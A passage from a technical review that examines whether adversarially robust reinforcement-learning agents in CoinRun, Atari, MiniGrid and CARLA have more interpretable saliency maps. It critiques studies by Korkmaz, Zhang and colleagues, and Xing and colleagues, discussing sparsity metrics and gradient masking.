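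However, these agents may be a poor choice for the experiment. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* (2022) reports that always taking one particular action in CoinRun earns about as much as the robust agent, however strong the attack. An agent that ignored the screen would be perfectly robust and have no visual features worth interpreting. The 2022 work therefore used two other games with randomly generated levels, FruitBot and Jumper. In FruitBot, its robust agent scored 28.8 on unseen levels without an attack, compared with 26.1 for a standard agent, so its robustness did not come from playing badly. Alternatively, placing the coins randomly in CoinRun might make repeating a single action much less successful.

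The comparison would also need agents that complete the same share of unseen levels, since a less capable agent might have fewer features to find. Each condition would need several agents, because ratings varied so much between the agents trained on 100 levels. Raters should see the same game frames for every agent, without its value estimates over time, and the number of ratings should be fixed in advance. Raters could also predict which hazard an agent will start running into after a feature is removed. Like the buzzsaw edit, this would test their understanding against the agent's behavior.

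The same agents could help answer both of Hilton and colleagues' open questions. Feature visualization would show whether adversarial training replaces the clouds of color with something recognizable. Measuring how much a small perturbation can change each feature in the standard agents would show whether the features people cannot interpret are also the easiest to reverse.

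## Atari agents trained to resist perturbed screens

The CoinRun features came from agents without robust training. For Atari games, Korkmaz (2021) compared robust and standard agents directly in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, mapping which pixels could change the agents' decisions in four games. The robust agents' maps were sparser, as they are for image classifiers, but not clearly easier to understand. Korkmaz trained the robust agents with a method from Zhang and colleagues, and some of the results depend on what that method penalizes.

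### A decision process with a false screen

The usual mathematical model of a game like Pong is a Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, rewards $R$ and the probability $p(s'\mid s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. Zhang and colleagues added a set $B(s)$ of states that an adversary may show the agent in place of $s$, and called the result a state-adversarial Markov decision process, or SA-MDP. If the agent follows policy $\pi$ and the adversary shows it $\nu(s)$, the value of a state is

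$$\tilde V(s) = \sum_a \pi\big(a\mid \nu(s)\big)\sum_{s'} p(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde V(s')\big]$$

Only the policy receives the false state $\nu(s)$, so the adversary can do harm only by changing the agent's action.

For a fixed policy, finding the strongest adversary is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the adversary's reward is the negative of the agent's. Finding the best policy is harder, partly because there may be no single policy that is best from every state. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept ordinary training and added a penalty to it. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses their framework.

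### Keeping the chosen action on top

For Atari, $B(s)$ contains every screen that differs from $s$ by at most $\epsilon$ at each pixel. Let $a^*(s)$ be the action with the highest Q-value on the clean screen. The penalty for a deep Q-network is

$$\mathcal{R}(\theta)=\sum_s \max\Big\{\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\;\max_{a\neq a^*(s)}\big[Q_\theta(\hat s,a)-Q_\theta(\hat s,a^*(s))\big],\;-c\Big\}$$

The expression in square brackets is a rival action's Q-value minus the chosen action's on an altered screen $\hat s$. Training looks for the altered screen and rival action that make this difference largest, then adjusts the weights to reduce it. Suppose "down" is the chosen action in Pong, $c$ is 0.05, and the worst altered screen gives "up" a Q-value of 0.58 and "down" 0.55. The penalty is 0.03. Once "down" leads by at least 0.05 on every allowed screen, a wider lead doesn't lower the penalty further.

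As in Huang and colleagues' attack, the agent's own choice on the clean screen serves as the correct label. If that choice is bad, training makes the agent stick to it more firmly. The agent plays on clean screens throughout training, and the altered screens are used only to compute the penalty.

Zhang and colleagues searched for the worst screen in two ways. The first was projected gradient descent, which is also used in adversarial training of classifiers. The second, convex relaxation, computes outer limits on how far each Q-value can move when the perturbation stays within the bound. If the chosen action still has the highest Q-value even at those limits, no allowed perturbation can change the agent's decision.

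Policy-gradient methods adjust the action probabilities directly, so they need a different penalty. Zhang and colleagues proved that the return an attack can destroy is at most a constant times the largest change it can cause in the action probabilities. They therefore penalized the distance between the action distributions on the clean and altered screens, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. When the actions are continuous and come from a Gaussian with mean $\mu(s)$ and fixed covariance $\Sigma$, this becomes

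$$\mathcal{R}(\theta)=\tfrac12\sum_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\big(\mu_\theta(\hat s)-\mu_\theta(s)\big)^{T}\Sigma^{-1}\big(\mu_\theta(\hat s)-\mu_\theta(s)\big)$$

The policy-gradient version discourages every shift in the agent's action, while the Q-learning version allows any change in the Q-values that keeps the same action highest by a safe margin. Zhang and colleagues tested the policy-gradient version on simulated walking robots instead of Atari.

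On Atari, the method makes agents robust to small perturbations. In a comparison by Oikarinen and colleagues, a standard deep Q-network won Pong 21–0 on clean screens but lost every point when an attack could change each pixel by 1/255, one step in an 8-bit image. Zhang and colleagues' agent kept its perfect score at 1/255 and 3/255 but lost almost every point at 5/255.

### Deleting one pixel at a time

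To see which pixels mattered to a decision, Korkmaz set a single pixel to zero, checked which action the agent now preferred, and looked up how much less that action had been worth on the original screen:

$$K(i,j) = Q\big(s,a^*(s)\big) - Q\big(s,\;\arg\max_a Q(Z_{i,j}(s),a)\big)$$

Here $Z_{i,j}(s)$ is the screen with pixel $(i,j)$ set to zero. Suppose the agent's Q-values for the original screen are 0.6 for "down" and 0.5 for "up". If setting a pixel to zero makes the agent prefer "up", then $K$ is 0.1 at that pixel. If the agent still prefers "down", $K$ is zero, however much the Q-values change.

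Korkmaz measured sparsity by dividing the sum of a map's absolute values by its Euclidean length:

$$S(K) = \frac{\|K\|_1}{\|K\|_2}$$

If $k$ pixels share the same value and all the others are zero, $S$ is $\sqrt{k}$, so $S^2$ is a rough count of the pixels that matter. The table gives the results for standard and robust agents, with this count added. The last column measures how spread out each map is.

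| Standard → robust | Sparsity index $S(K)$ | Equivalent number of pixels | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 53.7 → 20.5 | 2,887 → 419 | 8.83 → 0.08 |
| BankHeist | 38.4 → 4.9 | 1,475 → 24 | 0.0055 → about 0 |
| RoadRunner | 33.1 → 11.3 | 1,099 → 128 | 1.23 → 0.70 |
| Pong | 49.8 → 2.0 | 2,480 → 4 | 8.86 → 8.57 |

The index fell in every game, by a factor of 2.6 to 26. This is consistent with Lunk and colleagues' finding that robust classifiers have sparser gradients. They described such gradients as more interpretable, but Korkmaz's heatmaps suggest that sparsity alone is not enough for interpretability.

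In Freeway, the standard agent's map covered the part of the screen where the agent acts, as an observer would expect. The robust agent's map was a regular grid with no apparent connection to the game. In RoadRunner, the standard agent's map looked misplaced because its sensitive pixels lay in rows that the agent's character cannot reach. The robust agent's sensitive pixels lay mainly in one column elsewhere. In BankHeist, both agents were sensitive to similar small patches. Korkmaz identified the standard agent's patch as the fuel gauge, which matters because the player loses a life when the fuel runs out.

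Korkmaz hypothesized that adversarial training separates an agent's vulnerabilities from the features that matter for good play. The results for Freeway fit this hypothesis, but those for BankHeist and RoadRunner give it little support. Judging the maps by eye can also be misleading. The fuel gauge in BankHeist displays useful information in a place where the player's car never drives, so sensitivity to an unreachable part of the RoadRunner screen is not necessarily a mistake either.

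The Freeway grid may come from the network's architecture. Atari networks usually move their first layer of filters across the screen four pixels at a time, so an agent that responds weakly to everything could have sensitivity that repeats at the same interval. On an 84-by-84 screen, a grid with one point every four pixels has 441 points. If they all had equal values, the sparsity index would be 21, close to the measured 20.5. Korkmaz did not report the grid's spacing, so the match could be a coincidence. If the architecture does explain the grid, the map would accurately reflect the network, but an observer could learn almost nothing from it about how the agent plays.

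### What the scores measure

The sparsity index has a ceiling that depends on the number of pixels. Korkmaz did not state the screen size, but the scores fit the usual 84 by 84 pixels, or 7,056 in total, for which $S$ cannot exceed $\sqrt{7056} = 84$. This matters for a second kind of map, which records how much deleting a pixel changes the agent's action probabilities:

$$H(i,j) = -\sum_a \pi(s,a)\,\log \pi\big(Z_{i,j}(s),a\big)$$

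The probabilities come from the Q-values through a softmax, which gives higher-valued actions higher probabilities. In all four games, these maps scored between 83.9 and 84.0 for both agents. That looks like evidence that every pixel matters equally, but it follows from the formula. This quantity, the cross-entropy, is the sum of two parts:

$$H(i,j) = \underbrace{-\sum_a \pi(s,a)\log\pi(s,a)}_{\text{same for every pixel}} \;+\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(s,\cdot)\,\|\,\pi(Z_{i,j}(s),\cdot)\big)$$

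Only the second part depends on the deleted pixel. If it is small compared with the first, the map is almost constant and its index is close to 84, wherever the important pixels are. Subtracting the constant part would make the map much more informative. Korkmaz also considered $K$ the better measure, because it captures changes in the agent's decisions.

The entropy scores have a different problem because they depend on the scale of the Q-values. Korkmaz put each $K$ map through a softmax, turning its values into weights that add up to 1, and computed the entropy of those weights. The maximum is $\ln 7056 \approx 8.86$, when every pixel has the same value. A map with four pixels of value 1 and zeros everywhere else has an entropy of 8.86, almost the maximum. If the four values are 20 instead, the entropy is 1.39. The two maps describe the same behavior, because multiplying all of an agent's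 Q-values by 20 doesn't change any of its decisions.

This explains why the entropy and sparsity scores can contradict each other. The robust Pong agent's map has an entropy of 8.57, which suggests an even spread, but its sparsity index corresponds to about four pixels. The standard BankHeist agent's entropy suggests a single dominant pixel, but its index corresponds to about 1,475. The evidence for sparser maps depends on the index, $S(K)$, because it doesn't change with the scale of the Q-values.

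Even $S(K)$ partly measures robustness itself. Robust training penalizes changes of action, and $K$ is zero wherever deleting a pixel leaves the action unchanged. An agent that reacted only to one irrelevant pixel would have the lowest possible index, 1. An agent that follows the ball closely might rarely change its action when one pixel is deleted, because neighboring pixels still show where the ball is. Its map would then show the few exceptions instead of the pixels it normally uses. This could be why the robust Pong agent's map is equivalent to only four pixels, far fewer than the ball passes over during a game.

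Deleting a pixel is also unlike the changes used in training. Setting a mid-gray pixel to zero changes it by about 128 steps, while robust training allowed a change of one step at every pixel at once. An agent could resist one kind of change and still be sensitive to the other.

The study covers one robust training method, and no one rated the maps or used them to predict an agent's actions. A comparison with human players could make the judgments less subjective. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes earlier work in which Atari agents' saliency maps gradually grew more like human gaze during training, as their play improved. Measuring whether robust agents' maps are closer to human gaze than those of equally skilled standard agents would test the maps' plausibility, but not their faithfulness.

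### Smooth perturbations and brighter screens

Korkmaz also used Carlini and Wagner's method to compute the smallest perturbation that would change an agent's action, then separated that perturbation into spatial frequencies with a Fourier transform. High frequencies correspond to patterns that change from one pixel to the next, and low frequencies to broad, smooth variations. In the three games tested (RoadRunner, BankHeist and Freeway), the perturbations that changed robust agents' actions had more of their energy at low frequencies than those that changed standard agents' actions.

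This suggests that robust training reduces an agent's sensitivity to fine pixel noise, much as it does in classifiers. But a smooth perturbation doesn't necessarily mean anything to a person. An adversarial image for a robust classifier often looks like another class, but a person wouldn't see a gentle change in shading across a Pong screen as a reason to move the paddle up.

The perturbations in this experiment stayed below 1/255 per pixel, the limit that the robust agents had been trained to withstand. Korkmaz concluded that attacks can overcome the certified defense. But in their comparison, Oikarinen and colleagues used convex bounds to prove that no such perturbation could change the decision of Zhang and colleagues' Freeway agent on essentially any frame. The two results can't both be true of the same agent on the same frames. Korkmaz did not state which version of the agent was tested,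 and it may have been the one trained with projected gradient descent.

A uniform change in brightness is the smoothest perturbation possible. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested such natural changes on standard agents and on agents trained with the methods of Zhang and colleagues and of Oikarinen and colleagues. The changes also included small rotations, shifts, blur, changes of perspective and compression artifacts. Korkmaz measured their effect as the share of the possible loss in score:

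$$\mathcal{I} = \frac{\text{score on clean screens} - \text{score on changed screens}}{\text{score on clean screens} - \text{lowest possible score}}$$

In BankHeist and Pong, nearly every change to the screen ruined nearly every agent's performance, with losses close to 1. Rotating the BankHeist screen by 1.4 degrees was enough to do this. The main exception was Zhang and colleagues' robustly trained BankHeist agent, which lost only 0.003 under blur, compared with 0.983 for the standard agent and 0.985 for the agent trained with Oikarinen and colleagues' method.

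Korkmaz nevertheless concluded that standard agents are more robust to natural changes, based on a further test that varied the strength of each change. This test is more informative because the earlier settings were strong enough to ruin almost every agent. Over a wide range of strengths, the robust agents lost more performance. For instance, adding between 3.1 and 20 to every pixel destroyed a robust agent's performance but barely affected a standard one. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, that is roughly 3 to 20 times the bound used in training, so this finding doesn't contradict the robustness results. But it makes it unlikely that robust training had taught the agent to see the game as people do, since a slightly brighter screen would not bother a human player.

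Robust and standard agents may also share weaknesses. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (2021) tested a robust Pong agent on a perturbation made for a standard agent in another game, CrazyClimber, and the Pong agent's performance fell by 65.9%. Korkmaz took this to mean that the robust agent had learned similar non-robust features. But Zhang and colleagues' Pong agent withstood attacks designed for it at up to 3/255, so the CrazyClimber perturbation was probably larger than that, or Korkmaz's Pong agent was less robust than theirs. A large enough perturbation would disturb visible features too.

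### Sensitivity over a whole game

Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, returned to the comparison with a method based on gradients, which makes it closer to the work on classifiers. For each screen $s_i$ in ten games' worth of play, the method computes a gradient $g_i$, the direction in which a small change most quickly lowers the probability of the agent's preferred action. It then finds the single direction $z$ that best matches these gradients across the whole set:

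$$\mathcal{G} = \arg\max_{\|z\|_2=1}\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \langle z,\, g_i\rangle^2$$

$\mathcal{G}$ is the first principal component of the gradients, computed without subtracting their mean. It has one entry per pixel, so it can be drawn as an image. For a standard Pong agent, the image emphasized the area where the paddle moves up and down to hit the ball.

In BankHeist, Pong, Freeway and RoadRunner, the robust agents' maps were concentrated on small, separate areas, different from those in the standard agents' maps. Korkmaz called them non-robust features that remained after adversarial training, but in new places. However, a large gradient doesn't prove that a feature is non-robust. A good Pong agent has to be sensitive to the ball's position, and the standard agent's map highlighted a region that matters in the game. The maps show that robust agents are sensitive to different pixels,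 but not that those pixels are less relevant.

Some of the difference could also be chance. Korkmaz defined a score between 0 and 1 for how well the main direction from one set of screens accounts for the gradients on another. When the same agent played again on unaltered screens, the score was 0.99 in Freeway but only 0.49 in Pong. A single Pong map is therefore an unreliable summary of one agent, and comparing two agents from single maps is even less reliable. Korkmaz compared the robust and standard maps by eye, not with this score.

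The robust agents' sensitivity also varied more over time in RoadRunner and Freeway, with sharp peaks on some screens. Korkmaz described these peaks as extreme instability. They may have a more ordinary cause, because the size of the gradient depends on how close the agent's decision is. With two actions whose Q-values differ by $g$, it is

$$\|g_i\| = \frac{1}{T}\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{g/T}}\;\big\|\nabla_s\,(Q_1-Q_2)\big\|$$

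where $T$ is the temperature of the softmax. When the two actions are tied, the middle factor is 0.5. When $g$ is five times $T$, it is about 0.007, roughly 75 times smaller. An agent whose preferred action usually leads clearly will therefore have small gradients most of the time and peaks when two actions are nearly tied, even if its Q-values are equally sensitive on every screen. Korkmaz also plotted standardized gradients, which makes it hard to tell whether the robust agents' peaks were large in absolute terms. Plotting them against the gap between the best two actions would help separate instability from close decisions.

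### Why the argument from classifiers may fail here

A classifier has to separate classes that usually look different, and training can push their scores far apart. Robust training therefore tends to keep the classifier sensitive to visible differences and remove its sensitivity to other changes. But an agent's Q-values have to match the game's expected returns, so they can differ only as much as those returns do.

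In many situations the gap should be tiny. Suppose that the right move in Pong wins a point in 40 steps and the wrong move only delays it to 41. With a discount factor of 0.99, the two actions are worth 0.669 and 0.662. For a network that is roughly linear within the bound, the right move stays on top only if

$$Q(s,a^*)-Q(s,a) \;>\; \epsilon\,\big\|\nabla_s\big(Q(s,a^*)-Q(s,a)\big)\big\|_1$$

With $\epsilon = 1/255$, the absolute values of the gradient's entries can sum to at most about 1.7 in the close case. If the right move wins the point and the wrong one loses it, so that their values are 0.6 and −0.5, the limit is about 280. In the close case, the agent can avoid the penalty by exaggerating the gap between the two actions' values, which makes its Q-values less accurate, or by becoming almost insensitive to anything on the screen that distinguishes the actions. Neither would encourage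 it to learn more recognizable features.

Oikarinen and colleagues avoided this by weighting their penalty by the gap between the two actions, reasoning that switching between equally good actions does no harm. In the example above, the weight would be 0.007 for the close decision and 1.1 for the other. Robust training would then hardly affect the agent's gradients in close decisions, whether or not a person can read them. It is uncertain how often real games produce such near-ties.

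The penalties also leave part of each Q-value free because, as with a classifier's class scores, a change shared by all the Q-values doesn't affect the decision. Oikarinen and colleagues split each Q-value into the value of the state, which all actions share, and the advantage of a particular action, and made only the advantages robust. A gradient map of the value function, or of a single Q-value, could therefore remain as noisy as a standard agent's. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024) takes a different approach. It minimizes the largest error that a perturbation can cause in the Q-value itself:

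$$\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\big|\,y - Q_\theta(\hat s,a)\,\big|$$

Here $y$ is the target from the Bellman equation. This loss also constrains the part that all actions share, so agents trained with it would be more likely to produce readable value maps.

As in CoinRun, agents can also become robust by ignoring the screen. Some games reward repeating one action, whereas a classifier with balanced classes would perform only at chance if it always gave the same answer. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced the Atari games as a test for agents, reports that repeating one action scored 21.0 in Freeway, more than any of the five learning agents it tested. Zhang and colleagues' robust Freeway agent scored 30.0, and a standard one scored 33.9. The settings differed, so the scores are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that an agent can do fairly well in Freeway while mostly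 ignoring the traffic.

Atari screens also have a fixed layout, which lets agents score well by memorizing positions. In Pong, the paddles always move in the same two columns, so an agent can learn what to do when certain pixels are bright without learning to compare the heights of the ball and its paddle. In Korkmaz's 2023 tests, shifting the Pong screen by two pixels along one axis and one pixel along the other made the standard agent and both robust agents lose almost every point. The shift moves the ball and both paddles together, so an agent that relied on their relative positions should have done much better.

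Robust training is unlikely to remove this shortcut. Moving a bright ball by one pixel changes the pixels at its edges by far more than 1/255, so the shifted screen is outside the range of perturbations that training covers. Shifting the whole screen by a random amount in each training game would make absolute positions much less useful. If robust agents trained with these shifts had clearer maps than standard agents trained with them, the fixed layout would be a likely reason for the disappointing maps in Korkmaz's studies.

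## Agents trained to have readable gradients

Korkmaz found that Atari agents that had been through robust training had maps that were sparser but no easier to read. In *Policy Distillation with Selective Input Gradient Regularization for Efficient Interpretability*, Xing, Nagata and colleagues (2022) instead trained agents to have readable gradients and then measured how well those agents withstood attacks.

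Xing and colleagues originally wanted to compute saliency maps faster. Greydanus and colleagues had made maps by blurring patches of the screen. These maps highlighted sensible objects but took too long to compute for an agent that drives a car. Plain gradients were fast but noisy. Xing and colleagues therefore retrained each agent so that its gradient would highlight roughly what blurring highlights.

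### Learning from a teacher's saliency maps

The method turns a trained agent, the teacher, into a new agent, the student:

1. Train the teacher in the normal way.
2. Record screens from the teacher's play and make a blur-based saliency map of the teacher's policy for each one.
3. Start the student with random weights and penalize its gradient at every pixel where the teacher's map is below a threshold.
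4. Let the student play, and train it to give the same action probabilities as the teacher on the screens it encounters.

The last step is called policy distillation. It is there because changing a network's gradients could easily change its behavior too.

Let $B_i(s)$ be the teacher's blur-based saliency at pixel $i$ of screen $s$, and $G_i(s)$ the student's gradient-based saliency there. Both maps are divided by their largest value, so they run from 0 to 1. The loss is

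$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\Big[\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[B_i(s)\le\tau\big]\,G_i(s)\Big]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\theta}}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_t(s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(s)\big)\Big]$$

The first term averages over the recorded screens $D$ and the $N$ pixels of each. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 where the teacher's saliency is at most $\tau$ and 0 elsewhere. With $\tau = 0.1$, the value Xing and colleagues used, a pixel with a teacher saliency of 0.05 adds to the loss in proportion to the student's gradient there, while a pixel with a teacher saliency of 0.3 adds nothing, whatever the student's gradient. The term therefore trains the student to keep its gradient small where the teacher's saliency is low, but doesn't make it copy the teacher's map elsewhere.

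The second term, weighted by $\alpha$, is for distillation. It measures how far the student's action probabilities $\pi_\theta$ are from the teacher's $\pi_t$ on screens from the student's own play, $d_\theta$.

Because $G$ is relative to its own maximum, the student can't reduce the penalty by shrinking all its gradients equally. This avoids the problem that Etmann and colleagues noticed in their proposed alignment penalty. But the student can still reduce the penalty by making the gradient at one relevant pixel much larger, which would make the network easier to attack.

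### Three tasks

Xing and colleagues tried the method on three tasks. In a MiniGrid room of 8 by 8 tiles, a red agent must pick up a green object and leave a yellow and a blue one alone. In the Atari game Breakout, a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. In the driving simulator CARLA, the agent steers a car along a highway without hitting other vehicles. The teachers solved the MiniGrid task every time, averaged 320 points in Breakout and drove smoothly in CARLA, and the students performed about as well.

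In the examples Xing and colleagues show, the students' gradients highlight the paddle and ball in Breakout and mostly nearby vehicles in CARLA. The agent's own car doesn't stand out, they explain, because it is always in the same part of the image.

They measured the quality of the maps only in MiniGrid, on 10,000 screens. They counted the red agent and the green object as relevant and the empty black tiles as irrelevant, and left out the walls and the other two objects because their influence was uncertain. The AUC in the table is the probability that a random relevant pixel has higher saliency than a random irrelevant one, so guessing gives 0.5.

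| Saliency map | Saliency on relevant objects | Saliency on empty tiles | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, plain gradient | 56.04 | 278.10 | 0.840 |
| Teacher, integrated gradients | 67.79 | 232.09 | 0.900 |
| Teacher, blurring | 86.11 | 77.81 | 0.989 |
| Teacher, Guided Backpropagation | 82.84 | 35.67 | 0.993 |
| Student, plain gradient | 72.52 | 0.00 | 0.997 |

The student's plain gradient is far cleaner than the teacher's. However, Guided Backpropagation, which computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, already reached an AUC of 0.993 on the unchanged teacher. Retraining is therefore unnecessary if the only goal is a fast map with a high AUC. The student's map does have the advantage of showing the network's actual derivative.

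The test is also easy to pass. The relevant objects are colored and the empty tiles are black, so a map that copied the screen's brightness should score almost perfectly. The zero for empty tiles is also close to what the loss trains the student to produce. Blurring plain black changes nothing, so the teacher's map is low there and the penalty applies. The result confirms that the training worked, but it isn't independent evidence that the student's map is a good explanation.

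### More robust, at least to gradient attacks

Xing and colleagues then attacked the agents in MiniGrid and CARLA with the fast gradient sign method, a variant of it that accumulates gradients over several steps, projected gradient descent, and an attack from Zhang and colleagues' work on state-adversarial decision processes. This last attack searches for the screen that changes the action probabilities most. The students withstood all four attacks much better than the original agents. Students trained by distillation alone were only slightly more robust than the originals, so most of the gain came from the gradient penalty. The paper reports these results only as curves, averaged over 50 runs in MiniGrid and 20 in CARLA.

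There is good reason to expect some improvement in robustness, because the harm a small perturbation can do grows roughly with the sum of the gradient's absolute values. In the MiniGrid table, the total saliency on relevant objects and empty tiles falls from about 334 to 73. These values are relative to the largest gradient, so the table can't be used to tell whether that gradient changed size. If it stayed the same, an attack through those pixels would lose nearly four fifths of its effect.

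It is also unclear whether readability contributed to the gain in robustness. The penalty made the gradients both sparser and more sensible, and distillation alone does neither, so using it as the control can't separate the two effects. A better control would be a student trained with the same penalty on randomly chosen pixels. If it became equally robust, the gain would come from sparsity rather than the choice of pixels.

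### Gradient masking

All four attacks use the agent's gradient to decide how to change the screen, but the students had been trained to have almost no gradient over much of it. The attacks may therefore have failed because of gradient masking, where harmful perturbations still exist but the gradient is a poor guide to finding them.

Suppose a network rounds the brightness of each pixel to the nearest tenth before using it. Its gradient is zero almost everywhere, because a tiny change usually leaves the rounded value the same. But raising a pixel from 0.24 to 0.26 changes the rounded value from 0.2 to 0.3. The gradient would usually give an attack no direction to follow, but an attack that tried a few changes would succeed quickly.

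In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine published defenses for image classifiers and found that seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or numerically useless. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. Mądry and colleagues' version of adversarial training was one of the two defenses that did not rely on such gradients.

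A student could mask its gradients without anyone intending it. The penalty applies to the derivative only at the recorded screens, so the network could learn to be flat at such screens and steep just beyond them. Small gradients alone would not defeat the fast gradient sign method, because it uses only the sign of the gradient at each pixel. The attack would fail where the gradient is exactly zero, or where the sign at the clean screen is wrong for the rest of the allowed range.

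Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs:

- One-step attacks do more harm than iterative ones.
- Attacks without access to the network's gradients do better than attacks with it.
- Attacks with no limit on the perturbation still fail sometimes.
- Random search finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- Raising the limit doesn't make attacks more successful.

Xing and colleagues' attacks can't reveal the second or fourth sign, since both require an attack that doesn't use the student's gradient. A transfer attack would be the easiest to add. It computes the perturbation on the teacher, then applies it to the student's input. The teacher suits this unusually well because it acts almost identically to the student and nobody trained its gradients to vanish. *REGroup*, a 2020 paper on defending image classifiers, used attacks that need no gradient at all. One of them, SPSA,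 estimates useful directions by trying random changes and observing the output.

An adversary trained by reinforcement learning would not need the gradient either, only the rewards that follow its perturbations. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* tests its agents against a large and varied population of adaptive attackers, which is a much stricter test than four gradient attacks.

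Passing such tests would make masking unlikely but would not rule it out. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022), Popovic, Paudel and colleagues built a defense that shows none of the five signs but still owes its apparent robustness mainly to masking. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree, so the students' gain could be partly real and partly an artifact.

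### Readable gradients without robustness

A readable gradient does not rule out masking, even if it points toward something meaningful. One example is a defense called Ensemble Everything Everywhere, which classifies noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines the predictions of several layers. Attacks on it with no size limit produced images that resembled the target class, as attacks on robust classifiers do. It kept 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks.

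Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) reduced that to 11% with the same limit on the perturbation in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. They replaced the defense's unusual rule for combining predictions with a plain average, attacked that version, and applied the resulting perturbations to the original. They also averaged gradients over many runs to cancel the randomness. The classifier had perceptually aligned gradients but little robustness. Xing and colleagues' students are ordinary networks without random noise or special combining rules, so they lack these particular sources of gradient masking.

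Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, provide the best evidence that readable gradients can bring real robustness. They trained classifiers on unaltered images with an extra loss that pushes each class score's gradient toward a chosen direction. The loss depends only on the angle between the two, so shrinking the gradient doesn't lower it. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained with directions from a diffusion model was 55% accurate under AutoAttack's $\ell_2$ attacks and 24% under its $\ell_\infty$ attacks. A standard classifier scored zero on both, and one trained against $\ell_2$ attacks scored 61% and 20%. AutoAttack includes an attack that needs no gradients, so gradient masking is a less likely explanation for these results, although AutoAttack did overestimate the robustness of Ensemble Everything Everywhere.

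Ganz and colleagues also tried a much cruder target. They picked one arbitrary training image for each class and trained the network so that its gradients pointed toward that image. The network still reached 47% accuracy under $\ell_2$ attacks. The direction of one arbitrary image is probably not the true reason for a classification, so training a network to have particular gradients may make it more robust without making those gradients good explanations.

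### Do the student's maps describe the student?

The student's gradient map is the derivative of the student's own output, so it accurately describes the effect of very small changes. But an observer who sees a dark region will usually conclude that the student doesn't use that region, and that may be false.

The MiniGrid student's gradient on empty tiles is practically zero, yet the student has to react when the green object appears on one of them, since the object can be anywhere in the room. This is possible because a unit that responds only when a tile's green value exceeds 0.5 has no gradient on a black tile but responds strongly to a green one. The student therefore depends on the contents of tiles that are dark in its gradient map. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) notes the related limitation that gradients can be zero far from a decision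 boundary and so miss some of what makes an input important.

Xing and colleagues' formula for the map leaves out something else. Before rescaling, the saliency of pixel $i$ is

$$g_i=\Big|\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\frac{\partial \pi(a\mid s)}{\partial s_i}\Big| = \tfrac12\,\Big|\frac{\partial}{\partial s_i}\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)^2\Big|$$

The sum of squared probabilities is highest when the agent is certain of one action, so the map shows which pixels affect the agent's confidence. Suppose a Breakout agent gives "left" and "right" a probability of 0.49 each and "stay" 0.02. A pixel that moves probability from "right" to "left" has a saliency of zero, because the two changes cancel. The map would miss that pixel even though it could determine where the paddle goes, whereas the gradient of the difference between the two actions' scores would show it.

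Distillation doesn't guarantee that the student and teacher use the same information. Two policies can agree on every screen they have seen while relying on different pixels, if those pixels normally change together. Xing and colleagues compared the student's gradients with blur maps of the teacher. Blur maps of the student would be a better check because they would show whether the student reacts to larger changes in regions where its gradient is small.

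In the journal version, *Achieving efficient interpretability of reinforcement learning via policy distillation* (2023), Xing and colleagues trained Breakout students with thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. The maps looked much alike up to 0.7, but at 0.9 the penalty covered the whole paddle and the student's map showed less saliency there. A Breakout agent needs to know where its paddle is, so if this student played as well as the others, the high threshold made its map understate the paddle's importance. The researchers suggested that distillation restores gradients the agent needs for choosing actions, which would explain why the other maps were so similar.

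Work on classifiers gives reasons both to trust and to doubt saliency maps that have been shaped by training. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* used gradient penalties to train models that still generalized to test data, and took this as a sign that the penalties change why a model makes its predictions. *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019) trained networks to ignore features outside regions that experts had marked as relevant, for example in medical images. The networks often performed better on changed data, but the shift in their saliency toward the marked regions was a poor predictor of how well they generalized. *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (Heo, Joo and Moon, 2019) showed that retraining can drastically change a classifier's saliency maps while lowering accuracy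 by only about 1 to 2%. A sensible-looking map is therefore much weaker evidence about a network when the map was a training target.

### Training on the agent's own saliency

Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues (2022), in *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with a stronger requirement. Their method keeps the pixels with the highest saliency for a Q-value, blanks out the rest, and penalizes any change in that Q-value:

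$$\mathbb{E}_{s,a}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-Q(s\odot M(s,a),\,a)\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $M$ is 1 at the pixels to keep and 0 at the others. A second loss trains the network to predict this mask from an altered version of the image. The first loss works like a deletion test built into training. A student in Xing and colleagues' method can satisfy its penalty if its output barely changes under small changes to the current screen, but the first loss requires the Q-value to stay about the same when the masked pixels are removed completely. The network could still get information from the outline of the mask, which the method computes from the full image.

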